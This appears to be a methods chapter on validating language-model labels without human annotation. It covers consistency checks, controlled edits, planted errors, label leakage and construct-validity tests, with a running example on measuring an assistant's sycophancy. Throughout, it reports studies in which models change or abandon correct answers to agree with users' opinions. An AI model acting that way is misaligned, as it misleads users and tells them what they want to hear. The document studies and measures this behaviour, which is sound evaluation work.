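Another way to test a model without human labels is to ask it the same question in different forms. In *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) developed such a test for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The model first answers a multiple-choice question, then answers yes or no to each option separately. A consistent model answers yes to the option it chose and no to all the others.

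Let M be the probability that the model chooses an option in the multiple-choice question, Y the probability that it accepts the option on its own, and R the lowest probability with which it rejects any of the other options. The score is

consistency = √(M × √(Y × R))

calculated for each option, keeping the highest result. If M is 0.9, Y is 0.8 and R is 0.5, the score is about 0.75. Nothing in the formula depends on the right answer.

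Gu and colleagues tested 11 open models on six sets of questions. One model, InternVL-3.0, answered 93% of the multiple-choice questions in one set correctly but had an average consistency of 0.56. When it saw the options one at a time, it often failed to accept the right one and reject the others, a weakness that could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

Across the models, consistency correlated with ordinary accuracy at 0.54 to 0.92, depending on the questions. It correlated more strongly, at 0.84 to 0.97, with a score that also counted correct answers to the separate yes-or-no questions. Part of that correlation arises because both measures use the same yes-or-no answers. The researchers needed benchmarks with known answers to find these correlations, and they acknowledge that a biased model can be consistently wrong.

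### What these tests can reject

Contradictory answers reveal errors here as they do between two runs of a model, and they set a similar minimum on the error rates. If a model recovers the intended label on a share r of its own texts, its error rates in writing and labelling must add up to at least 1 − r. When Hansen used a five-point sentiment scale, the model recovered "mostly negative" on only 7% of the texts modelled on the news article and 5% of those modelled on the Reddit comment. The model did not distinguish that category from its neighbours consistently across writing and labelling, and the company could reject such a scale without paying any readers.

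A model may fail this test because of its writing, even if its labels are good. Hansen points out that a model might recognise hate speech but refuse to produce it. A low similarity score is even harder to interpret, since it can result from a wrong label, a poor writing prompt or an embedding model that fails to capture the relevant difference. The company could at least compare each reply with texts written for every label to see which set it most resembles. If the reply is no closer to the texts for its own label than to those for other labels, the similarity score doesn't support that label.

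## Testing labels with controlled changes to the text

Researchers can also test a labelling model by changing a text in a known way and checking whether the label changes or stays the same as expected. They don't need to know the right label for either version, only whether the two labels should match. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it on programs whose correct output nobody knows. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) summarises a review of 1,024 papers that found 191 such expectations for language tasks. For example, paraphrasing a text should not change its label, while turning "Smith sued Jones" into "Jones sued Smith" should reverse any label that records who sued whom.

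### Edits that preserve the construct and edits that change it

An edit is construct-preserving if the correct label stays the same and construct-changing if it doesn't. The same edit can be either, depending on the construct. For example, rewriting a reply in formal language changes its tone but not how sycophantic it is. You can't tell which kind an edit is from its size. Replacing "some" with "all" can make a true claim false, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its claims unchanged.

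Suppose the company shows its labelling model each conversation together with the assistant's answer to the same question from a user who gave no opinion. In the vaccine conversation, the two answers match. Adding blank lines or rewording the user's question preserves the construct. The construct changes if the answer to the user who gave no opinion is replaced with one that calls the evidence mixed, because in the edited record the assistant has changed its answer to suit the other user.

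The label should therefore change from "not sycophantic" to "sycophantic". A model that follows the company's rule will label both versions sycophantic, because the rule ignores the extra answer. The company can find this fault without having anyone read the replies.

### Two rates that don't limit each other

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure a judge's response to each kind of edit with a separate rate:

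- **S** is the share of construct-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same.
- **R** is the share of construct-changing edits after which the verdict changes.

A perfect judge would score 1 on both S and R, but neither rate limits the other, because they count different pairs of texts. For any s and r between 0 and 1, a judge could keep its verdict after a share s of the preserving edits and change it after a share r of the changing ones. For example, a judge that answers "not sycophantic" to everything has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. We therefore can't infer R from evidence that a judge ignores length and formatting.

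Averaging the two rates would be misleading, since both of these useless judges would get 0.5. If a judge can't tell the two kinds of edit apart and changes its verdict after a share q of all edits, its S is 1 − q and its R is q. These add up to 1, so only a sum above 1 is evidence that a judge responds to the construct or to something that accompanies it.

Perfect scores on both rates don't prove the labels are right, because R counts a change in either direction. A model that swapped the two labels every time would score 1 on both. A tester who knows which version is sycophantic can catch this by counting only changes in the right direction.

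### What judges miss in scientific claims

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They started with sentences that matched the evidence and made two kinds of construct-changing edit. Scope edits broadened a claim, for example from an improvement in one river basin to an improvement in all basins. Strength edits made a claim more definite, for example by changing "may improve" to "improves". The construct-preserving edits changed only formatting, formality or the order of clauses.

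Seven models scored the sentences, and the researchers chose cut-offs to turn the scores into verdicts. They compared the models at settings where S was at least 0.90, because a more sensitive cut-off can raise R while lowering S. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the models changed their verdicts about six times as often after edits that mattered as after edits that didn't, but still missed about two thirds of the edits that mattered.

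| Edit | What it changes | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Present one observation as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Remove the conditions of the finding | Strength | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Strength | 23.5% |
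| Remove a hedge ("may") | Strength | 21.0% |
| Change formatting, formality or clause order | Neither | 2.9% to 8.4% |

R was 0.383 for scope edits and 0.262 for strength edits, a gap of 12 percentage points with an uncertainty range of 5 to 19. All seven judges had a gap in the same direction, although for Llama 4 Scout it was only 0.3 points. The two groups overlap, since judges noticed missing conditions, a strength edit, more often than two of the four scope edits. A different grouping, which the researchers tried afterwards, explained the results slightly better. It is therefore safer to conclude that judges often overlook a missing hedge than that scope and strength are the two categories that matter.

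Most of the judges were small, cheap models, so the strongest current models may do much better than the best judge tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had an R of 0.561. A change to the text may also shift a judge's score without moving it past the cut-off. Chen and colleagues describe the study as covering four domains but give no separate results for them. In their abstract, they claim that telling a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but they did not run that experiment.

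### Who decides what an edit changes

R is meaningful only if the construct-changing edits change the correct verdict. If a language model is used to determine which edits do, the test is circular again, because that model and the judge may miss the same changes.

An early version of Chen and colleagues' study had this flaw. A second model had to confirm that each edit strengthened the claim, and it rejected all 12 strength edits. In its notes, it classed the wording as changed but the change as unimportant. Keeping this check would have limited the test to edits that a model could recognise as strengthening the claim, and the judges would have looked more sensitive than they were.

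In the final version, one model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked that the facts and style were unchanged. Three people who didn't know which sentence was the original then decided which one, if either, claimed more than its evidence supported. The judge models came from other families.

The annotators also found faults in edits that were supposed to preserve the construct. When asked to lengthen sentences, the first model added phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. The annotators judged that about two thirds of the longer sentences in one batch of 46 no longer matched the original claim. Blocking such phrases with a word list reduced this share to about a tenth. The annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes a claim, and the researchers excluded edits that lengthened or elaborated a sentence.

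This study therefore still required human annotation. Three people each judged 478 pairs, of which 342 were usable. But they had to do this only once, and researchers can now use the same pairs to test any number of models and prompts for this construct.

Other studies suggest that models are poor substitutes for these annotators. In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), models rewrote texts to change their labels, and people and models then judged whether the labels had changed. Even the best model judge's estimate of the success rate differed from the human estimate by about 23 percentage points on average, though people checked only 45 texts.

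*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes the RAND Corporation's software for stress-testing language models used as judges. Models both write edits that should reverse a verdict and check them, and human review is optional. Human reviewers accepted the edits for three benchmarks unchanged, but each sample had only ten items. On a fourth benchmark, which records AI agents carrying out tasks, reviewers had to revise 14 of the 16 transcripts in which a model had tried to introduce a violation.

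### Planted facts and errors

Sometimes the definition of the construct determines how an edit should change the label. If the label records whether sales went up, changing "from 40 to 60" to "from 60 to 40" must reverse it. If the label records whether a source supports an answer, deleting the only supporting passage must change it. A program can make both edits without anyone having to judge the result.

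Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted false claims to test judges that compare answers with source passages. For example, a model changed a reported 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games to 35%. Other models answered questions from the altered passages. Three judges then checked the answers against the original passages without being told what had changed. When an answer repeated the planted claim, the judges flagged an error 84.6% of the time.

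With a planted claim, we know the correct label for only one part of an answer. The judges also flagged many answers that seemed to avoid the planted claim, and these looked like false alarms. People reviewed 25 of them and confirmed none as a false alarm. Some answers contained other errors, some had repeated the planted claim after all, and some were unclear. Planted claims are therefore a good way to estimate recall, but they can't be used to estimate precision unless someone checks the rest of the text.

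The study also relied on a model, GPT-5.4, to check whether each answer had adopted the planted claim, and the same model was one of the three judges. For a number such as 35%, a text search could often have made this check instead.

Planting an error in a text does not always change the construct being labeled. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model plant single errors in medical answers, such as a wrong dose or a missed warning sign. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In about 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. If the construct is clinically important error, the edits in the remaining reviews may not have changed it.

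These planted errors tested the scoring rules as well as the models that applied them. Medical benchmarks often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a model checks one by one. The errors were planted without reference to the rubrics, and the most common result was a tie between the original and altered answers. On HealthBench, one such benchmark, the original won 59.9% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win, compared with 50% for guessing.

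Errors in doses and numerical thresholds were among the hardest for the rubrics to catch, although the clinicians largely agreed that these errors mattered. If a rubric doesn't mention the dose, even a perfect grader has no reason to deduct points for a wrong one.

### Reversing the user's opinion

The company's construct suits this kind of test because it already describes the effect of a change. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) makes this point about sycophancy in general. The company can change the user's opinion, keep everything else the same and count how often the answer changes.

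Suppose it asks a question with two possible answers, A and B, 20 times with a user who favours A and 20 times with a user who favours B. The assistant must reply with one letter, which a program can read. The dependence on the user's opinion is

D = share answering A when the user favours A − share answering A when the user favours B

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers A when the user favours A | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
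| Answers A when the user favours B | 18 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Dependence on the opinion (D) | 0 | 0.55 |
| Replies the company's rule flags | 20 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

The first assistant prefers A and gives the same answers to both users, so the user's opinion doesn't appear to affect its answers. The rule still flags half of its replies, 18 that agree with the first user and two that agree with the second. The second assistant often switches to the user's side, and the rule flags more of its replies. But the number of flags alone doesn't show that one assistant is sycophantic and the other isn't.

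In this balanced test, the company could calculate D from the share of replies flagged, which always equals (1 + D)/2. This formula holds only because half the users favour each answer. If 90% of users favoured A, as they might when A is true, the rule would flag 82% of the first assistant's replies even though D would still be 0.

Twenty repetitions are enough to detect a large dependence but not to measure it precisely. The estimate of 0.55 has an uncertainty range of roughly 0.30 to 0.80, and when the measured value is 0, the true dependence could still be almost 0.2. Averaging over many questions narrows these ranges.

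The test gives a rate for each question, so it can't identify which of the second assistant's 18 replies to the first user would have been different without the opinion. The company can still use it to check labels in bulk. If the labels capture sycophancy, the model should flag few replies to questions where D is near zero and more where D is high. This check requires no human annotation and uses neither the company's rule nor its labelling model.

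### Reversal tests in published research

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, ran almost the same test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. For each of 25 topics, the user stated one opinion in 20 trials and the opposite opinion in another 20. Buchan prompted the model to talk like a friend and say whether it agreed, yes or no. A program classified the answers, matching human readings in 95% to 96% of a sample of 100.

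The model had a fairly stable preference for books over films. It agreed with 90% of users who preferred books but only 15.8% of users who preferred films. Testing only the users who preferred books would have made it look sycophantic. On cats and dogs, it agreed with 100% of users who preferred cats and 95% of those who preferred dogs. If a "no" counts as choosing the other side, D is about 0.06 for books and films and 0.95 for cats and dogs.

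The opinion test in *Don't Blame The Preferences* still uses the one-sided approach. Users describe their background and beliefs, then ask which of two positions the model supports. Repeating each question for a user with opposite beliefs would show whether the model had adapted its answer to the user or would have given it anyway. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) applies this reversal to personal conflicts. If a model clears both people of blame when each presents their own side, its judgments are inconsistent regardless of who was right.

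Buchan's results depended heavily on the prompt. On the seven topics where the model usually agreed with both sides, average agreement was 93% with the friendly prompt, 5% with a neutral one and 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. A company should therefore run the test with the instructions its real assistant uses.

The yes-or-no format is also a weakness, because a model might say yes to both sides if it is biased toward the word "yes". Asking for A or B avoids this, but a model may favor whichever option comes first. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) presents each of 60 disputes four ways, with the user on either side and the positions in either order, for a total of 240 prompts.

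When a test has the user challenge the model's answer, it also needs a control conversation without the challenge. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran both versions on eleven recent commercial models. In some conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer about 26% of the time even when the user hadn't objected. A test without this control would count such changes as sycophancy.

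The wording of the challenge also mattered. On 240 short moral stories, an opposing opinion made GPT-5-mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control, while a mild challenge that gave no opinion added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the mild challenge 22. The company's reversal test would therefore be a poor guide to how its assistant responds to "Are you sure?" The effect of an opinion was also about 40 points larger on questions where the model was already undecided, so a test of easy questions would understate the problem.

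Researchers can separate harmful changes from helpful ones by using questions with known answers. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 open models, with a correct user opinion, an incorrect one or none. A program compared each answer with the known one. Every model was most accurate when the user suggested the right answer and least accurate when the user suggested a wrong one.

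Averaged across topics, an incorrect opinion made the models abandon a correct answer 19.5% of the time, while a correct opinion led them to fix a wrong answer 52.8% of the time. The company's definition counts both as sycophancy because both answers changed in response to an opinion. But a model that doesn't know an answer may reasonably treat a user's suggestion as evidence. The test can't show whether such cases should count as sycophancy. If the company wants to exclude them, it has to revise its definition.

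Tests that use planted opinions can also be flawed. Seo and colleagues had a model write the incorrect suggestions. One of the questions on which models most often switched answers was what sort of creature a water moccasin is. For questions like this, the "incorrect" suggestion was sometimes just a broader or narrower category, as "reptile" is to "snake", so adopting it wasn't clearly a mistake.

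### Surface clues that give the label away

The way a test set is made can also make it too easy through label leakage, in which features unrelated to the construct reveal the label. For example, if most of the sycophantic examples are long and most of the others are short, a model can score well by measuring length.

Chen and colleagues looked for leakage in five public datasets used to validate judges. They trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and short sequences of letters. In four of the datasets, each label marks the better of two responses. The predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of these labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

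The highest figure, 67.4%, was for human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers. In another set, RewardBench, choosing the shorter response was right 59.7% of the time, even though its designers tried to control for length. The lowest figure, 54.7%, was for RM-Bench, whose designers wrote each response in several styles.

Anyone with a labelled set and a laptop can run a similar check:

1. **Measure the surface.** For each text, record its length and count punctuation marks, digits, capital letters and line breaks. Short letter sequences can go into a separate predictor, since they also carry some of the content.
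2. **Split the data.** Divide the texts into five parts, keeping texts from the same source together so that the predictor can't recognise a topic it has already seen.
3. **Train and test.** Fit a logistic regression on four parts, predict the labels in the fifth and repeat until every part has been the test. For pairs, use the differences between the two texts and randomise which comes first.
4. **Shuffle the labels.** Repeat the procedure with the labels in random order. If the score stays above chance, there is a mistake in the procedure.
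5. **Compare the scores.** Set the predictor's score beside the labelling model's score and the agreement between people, all corrected for chance.

The predictor should see the texts in the same form as the labelling model, either singly or in pairs. On a chance-corrected scale, the leakage results are similar for the two forms, at 0.30 for single texts and 0.35 for pairs in MT-Bench, and 0.30 and 0.25 in RewardBench. Chen and colleagues argue that single texts made the leakage look much milder, but they compare a chance-corrected figure for single texts with a raw percentage for pairs.

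Leakage reduces what we can conclude from a high score. The company's model had a kappa of 0.49 against its trained readers. If a predictor that used only length and punctuation reached 0.45, the company would have little evidence that its model was detecting anything subtler. Leakage doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, though, since people may prefer longer answers because those answers contain more useful information.

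An edit may also change features of the text that have nothing to do with the construct. In the study of scientific claims, scope edits tended to lengthen sentences and strength edits to shorten them, so Chen and colleagues checked that length didn't explain the gap between the two. The company should do the same with any replies it edits. If a predictor can tell the edited replies from the originals by their punctuation, a high R may mean only that the labelling model reacted to the punctuation.

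## Testing labels against known groups, outcomes and predicted relations

Besides editing texts to see how a model's labels change, researchers can leave the texts alone and check whether the labels vary with other things as they should. If the company's labels capture sycophancy, the "sycophantic" label should be more common on topics where the assistant often changes its answer to suit the user, and it shouldn't simply follow the assistant's politeness. Researchers can test these predictions without knowing the right label for any particular reply.

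### Networks of expected relations

The idea comes from psychology, where tests of traits such as anxiety have no answer key. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things. A researcher uses the network to predict patterns in test scores, then collects data to check the predictions.

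They illustrate this with an invented test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Its scores also correlate at 0.45 with how tense a student seems to his fraternity brothers and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, though they should if the test measured ambition. None of these other measures is a definitive measure of anxiety, but ambition can't easily explain the whole pattern.

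Researchers use three main kinds of prediction:

- **Convergent tests.** The labels should correlate with other measures of the construct, or of something closely related to it.
- **Discriminant tests.** The labels should have little correlation with things that are supposed to be different.
- **Known-groups tests.** The labels should differ between groups that ought to differ on the construct.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the use of known groups with a scale of attitudes to the church, which its developers checked by comparing churchgoers with people who didn't attend. Finding no difference would have counted heavily against the scale. But a perfect match between scores and attendance would also have been suspicious, because attending church isn't the same as liking it.

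A correlation with an outcome can also be too high for the labels to be valid. If sycophancy explains 10% of the variation in user complaints, even a perfect measure of sycophancy would correlate with complaints at only √0.10, or about 0.32. If the company's labels correlated with complaints at 0.60, they would have to reflect something else that annoys users.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports a known-groups test of an eight-item questionnaire about how sycophantic a chatbot seems. In two studies, a total of 586 participants read conversations with chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. The flattering chatbots scored higher overall and on all three parts of the scale, which cover uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. This was an easy test because the instructions changed agreement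 and flattery together, so a questionnaire that detected only flattery would also have passed.

Published studies often rely on only one kind of evidence to validate labels. Desai and colleagues found that 28 of the 42 labelling tasks with any validation used only one kind. The problem predates language models. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

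### Why the methods have to differ

Two measures can also correlate because they use the same method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that every score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. They define reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible.

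A 1934 study measured children's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, using ratings by classmates and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The classmates probably had a general impression of each child that influenced all their ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect. Someone who had only those ratings might have concluded instead that courteous children are usually honest.

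Campbell and Fiske ask researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more highly than measures of different traits by different methods and, ideally, more highly than measures of different traits by the same method.

By this standard, asking a second model to apply the company's rule mostly tests reliability. The opinion-reversal test differs more from the original labeling method because no language model has to judge the replies.

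### From predictions to a range of estimates

Language models have made it cheap to try many prompts for the same construct, and a researcher could keep trying until one of them gives a welcome result. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Construct Validity*, a lecture for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describe a way to use predicted relations to limit that choice. It has four steps:

1. **List the candidates.** The researcher writes down a menu of measures, such as several prompts for sycophancy, and puts them on a common scale.
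2. **Write each prediction as an inequality.** Let m be a candidate measure, Z something related to the construct, W something distinct from it, and Q any other variables to hold constant. The predictions are then
   - convergent: corr(m, Z | Q) ≥ c
   - discriminant: |corr(m, W | Q)| ≤ d
   - known groups: (mean of m in the high group − mean of m in the low group) / σ ≥ δ

   where σ is the standard deviation of m, and c, d and δ are thresholds that the researcher has to justify.
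3. **Discard the failures.** The measures that satisfy every inequality form the admissible set.
4. **Repeat the final analysis.** The researcher runs it with each admissible measure and reports the lowest and highest estimates.

Suppose the company wants to know whether sycophancy makes users come back more often. It writes three prompts for labeling the assistant's replies. With the comparison prompt, the model also gets the assistant's answer to the same question without the user's opinion, and checks whether the opinion changed the answer. With the flattery prompt, the model checks whether the assistant tries to please the user. With the correction prompt, it checks whether the assistant leaves a user's mistake uncorrected.

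The company runs all three on replies about 300 topics and calculates the share of replies that each prompt marks on each topic. For Z, it uses how often the assistant's answer flips in the opinion-reversal test. For W, it has people rate the replies for politeness. For the groups, it compares feedback on users' own work with factual questions, because its readers had earlier found more sycophancy in feedback. (The original rule would have failed this last test, since it marked more of the factual answers.)

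| | Correlation with answer-flipping | Correlation with politeness | Group difference | Extra weekly visits per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | At least 0.4 | At most 0.3 | At least 0.5 | |
| Comparison prompt | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Flattery prompt | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Correction prompt | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.04 |

The flattery prompt fails the test because it is too closely related to politeness. The company therefore reports a range of 0.04 to 0.10 extra visits. Without the test, the range would have been 0.04 to 0.25, and a company that had tried only the flattery prompt would have reported 0.25.

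Dell and Rambachan also recommend reporting the slack, the distance between each measure and each threshold. The comparison prompt clears the answer-flipping threshold by 0.22, but the correction prompt clears it by only 0.04. With 300 topics, the correction prompt's true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.34 to 0.53, so the prompt may not belong in the admissible set. A proper uncertainty range has to allow for this possibility as well as for the error in each estimate of visits.

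The range covers only the prompts on the menu. If all three measure the wrong thing, the true effect may lie outside it.

### Repeatable scores that didn't match a survey

*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) compared model-written scores with a measure obtained by a different method. It used the European Commission's public consultation on AI regulation, which drew 857 submissions from companies, public authorities, charities and others in 2020 and 2021. In 348 cases, the same organisation or person both wrote a text and answered survey questions about AI. The survey asked them to rate, from 0 to 5, how concerned they were about safety and about rights, and how important they thought it was that AI systems be explainable.

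Batzdorfer and Santagiustina had Qwen3.5, a large open model, score each text on the same three subjects, using the same scale. They ran it five times and measured agreement between the runs with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated scores are identical.

| | Agreement between the five runs | Correlation with the survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.995 | 0.029 |
| Rights | 0.996 | 0.176 |
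| Explainability | 0.994 | 0.097 |

The model gave almost the same scores every time, but its safety scores were essentially unrelated to the concern people had reported. The scores also did poorly on the discriminant test. The model's rights score correlated almost as highly with the survey answer on explainability (0.162) as with the answer on rights.

Part of the reason could be that the prompt and the survey measured different things. The model labeled whether the text talked about safety risks, while respondents reported how concerned they were. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina tried a second prompt, which told the model to predict the survey answers and gave it examples. The correlations were still only 0.046 to 0.163, so the first prompt's wording can't have been the main problem.

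The study treats the survey as an imperfect measure. Survey answers may bunch at the top of the scale, which would weaken any correlation, and people write to a regulator for different reasons than they fill in a questionnaire. The study therefore shows only that the scores can't stand in for reported concern. The scores might still be a good measure of how much a submission emphasises each subject, but that would need its own test.

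The mismatch also varied between groups. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina standardised both sets of scores and subtracted each group's survey average from its text average. The difference was +1.00 for 38 business associations and −0.70 for 15 public authorities. The text scores therefore made the business associations look much more worried, relative to the authorities, than their survey answers did.

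In the paper, respondents with high concern about safety supported explainability more strongly, by about 1.4 points, whether or not their texts matched their survey answers. This reassuring result can't validate the model's text scores, because both measures came from the survey. The shared questionnaire may also account for some of the relation.

### Information that the text leaves out

The baseball study in *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) had a closer match between the text and the outcome. After games played by five Major League Baseball teams in 2025, fans rated their overall experience from 0 to 10 and described it in their own words. OpenAI models predicted the ratings from the descriptions alone. Hong and colleagues compared four combinations of prompt and model on 9,961 responses.

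| | Exactly right | Within one point | Average error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, basic prompt | 36% | 67% | −0.96 |
| GPT-4.1, customised prompt | 39% | 69% | −0.83 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, customised prompt | 20% | 61% | −1.18 |
| GPT-5.2, customised prompt | 32% | 67% | −1.09 |

The two prompts for GPT-4.1 gave predictions within one point of each other 99.8% of the time, but even the better prompt's predictions were within one point of the fan's own rating only 69% of the time. Comparing the prompts only with each other would have missed most of the error.

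When the best combination was off by two points or more, its prediction was too low 86% of the time. Fans often wrote about long queues or trouble leaving the car park after a game they had enjoyed. One fan described an exciting win and a very unpleasant encounter with a vendor and rated the day 8, but the model predicted 4.

These predictions would easily pass a convergent test, because their rank correlation with the ratings was 0.82. They would also do well on a discriminant test, since they correlated at only 0.29 to 0.52 with ratings of specific things such as staff or parking. But a correlation doesn't show whether the scores are at the right level. The best combination caught 94% of the fans who reported a poor experience, but only 57% of the fans it flagged had reported one. It therefore flagged about 65% more fans than actually reported a poor experience. A company that wants to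 know how often its assistant is sycophantic needs to check the rate as well as the correlations.

Hong and colleagues attribute the errors partly to models giving too much weight to complaints, which a better prompt can partly correct, and partly to descriptions not recording how the fan weighed the good against the bad. If two fans both write "great time" and one chooses 8 while the other chooses 10, no reader can get both exactly right. Accuracy varied far more with the kind of text than with the choice of prompt. The best combination was within one point for 86% of texts with only positive words and 44% of those with only negative words.

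The argument about missing information is sound, but the study doesn't show how much of the error missing information explains. When the model predicted a rating between 4 and 8, the fans' ratings averaged 0.7 to 2.2 points higher. A researcher with some of the fans' ratings could correct this consistent gap without more information about individual fans. The limit set by the text is therefore probably higher than 69%, and only the errors that remain after this correction could be due to missing information.

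Labels can match an outcome poorly because the text lacks the necessary information or because the labels themselves are poor. One way to distinguish these causes is to test how well people predict the outcome when given more information than the text, as the speed-dating study did by showing some people the videos.

### Labels that measure a correlate

A prompt can satisfy every restriction and still measure something else. Suppose the company's model marks replies in which the assistant sounds unsure. These labels could pass all three of the company's tests. They would probably correlate with answer-flipping, because Huang and Zhang found that opinions sway models far more on questions where the models are already undecided. They need not correlate much with politeness, and the assistant may well be less sure about a user's poem than about a historical date.

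Simple algebra shows how little a single correlation guarantees. Let r be the correlation between the labels and answer-flipping, and q the correlation between answer-flipping and true sycophancy. For the three correlations to be consistent, the correlation between the labels and true sycophancy must be at least

rq − √((1 − r²)(1 − q²))

For the comparison prompt, r is 0.62. If q is 0.7, the minimum correlation between the labels and sycophancy is −0.13, so the two could be unrelated. If q is 0.9, the minimum rises to 0.22. For the correction prompt, where r is 0.44, the minimum is about zero even if q is 0.9. Using a few very good auxiliary measures is therefore better than using many mediocre ones, as Dell and Rambachan also advise.

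The usual solution is to add predictions that would fail if the rival explanation were true. The company could ask the assistant each question repeatedly without any user opinion and measure its uncertainty by how much its answers vary. It could then correlate the labels with answer-flipping while holding uncertainty constant. The correlation may fall even for a good prompt, because uncertainty makes an assistant easier to sway, but it shouldn't disappear.

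These tests can rule out particular rival interpretations but never all of them. Campbell and Fiske accept that a researcher can show that a measure differs from two other traits but cannot show that it differs from every other trait. Dell and Rambachan likewise say that their method finds measures consistent with the predictions, which doesn't establish that the construct causes the scores. The causal view of validity requires that causal link.

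Passing also doesn't guarantee that the final estimate is right. Camuffo and colleagues warn that labels give misleading estimates when their errors are related to other variables in the analysis, even if the average error is small. If the comparison prompt led the model to label warmth as sycophancy, as the second rater did in the earlier example, the estimate of 0.10 could be too high even though the prompt passed.

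### When one model makes all the measures

The company might save money by having its labelling model rate politeness and answer-flipping too, but this would bring back the circularity that the network was supposed to avoid. Campbell and Fiske describe the same problem in studies of people. If a theory predicts that traits A and B correlate with each other but not with C, and a researcher measures A and B by questionnaire and C by watching behaviour, the data can fit the theory just because A and B share a method.

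Language models also show halo effects. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined the scores that model judges gave to different traits of the same essays. After the researchers allowed for the essays' overall quality, the scores still had an average correlation of 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49 across individual judges. Human raters weren't clearly better, since the correlations for the same raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 or from 0.36 to 0.59, depending on how the researchers calibrated the scores.

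A halo effect, in which the model's overall evaluation of a reply influences all its ratings, would distort the company's tests. Sycophancy ratings might correlate too highly with answer-flipping, which could let a bad prompt pass, and with politeness, which could make a good one fail.

Dell and Rambachan propose including at least some well-accepted measures made by a different method, and saying which predictions depend on them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) took a similar approach. Model judges rated all 2,500 responses in its test of behaviour, but the researchers used human ratings of 300 responses as their main standard because the judges might share biases with the models under test.

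Cronbach and Meehl's history of the thermometer suggests that a well-accepted measure can help validate a new one, even though the accepted measure also needs validating, and so does whatever validates it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt. Touch was a rough measure, but it was good enough to start with because it was a different kind of measure from the thermometer. Thermometers then turned out to give more regular results than touch, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and scientists stopped treating touch as the standard.

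### Thresholds chosen after the results

The company could also get the range it wants by changing the thresholds, and it could easily defend the change afterwards. If it raised the minimum correlation with answer-flipping from 0.4 to 0.5, only the comparison prompt would pass, and the company could report a single estimate of 0.10. If it raised the limit for politeness from 0.3 to 0.5, all three prompts would pass and the range would be 0.04 to 0.25.

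Registering the prompts, predictions and thresholds before looking at the data prevents this. Austin et al. (2025) recommend predicting a number for each correlation, which leaves less room for interpretation than predicting that it will be "moderate". In one study they describe, researchers predicted how a scale for truthful communication would correlate with 32 other measures. They predicted correlations of 0.58 with honesty, 0.10 with openness and −0.48 with a tendency to bullshit, and found 0.61, 0.00 and −0.45.

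Researchers may find such predictions hard to make, so Austin et al. used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to generate them. Across nine scales, the models' predictions were about as accurate as those of experts. But some of the experts' predictions and the actual results were already online, and the models might have had access to them. If the company uses the same model to label the replies and to predict how sycophancy should relate to other variables, one misunderstanding could affect both the labels and the predictions used to test them.

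Registration stops researchers from changing a threshold later, but they can still register a lenient one. It also doesn't help if they have already rewritten the prompt many times to match the auxiliary measure. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina point out that such a prompt may do well even on new data from the same source, because it has been tuned to predict that measure, which may not be the construct.

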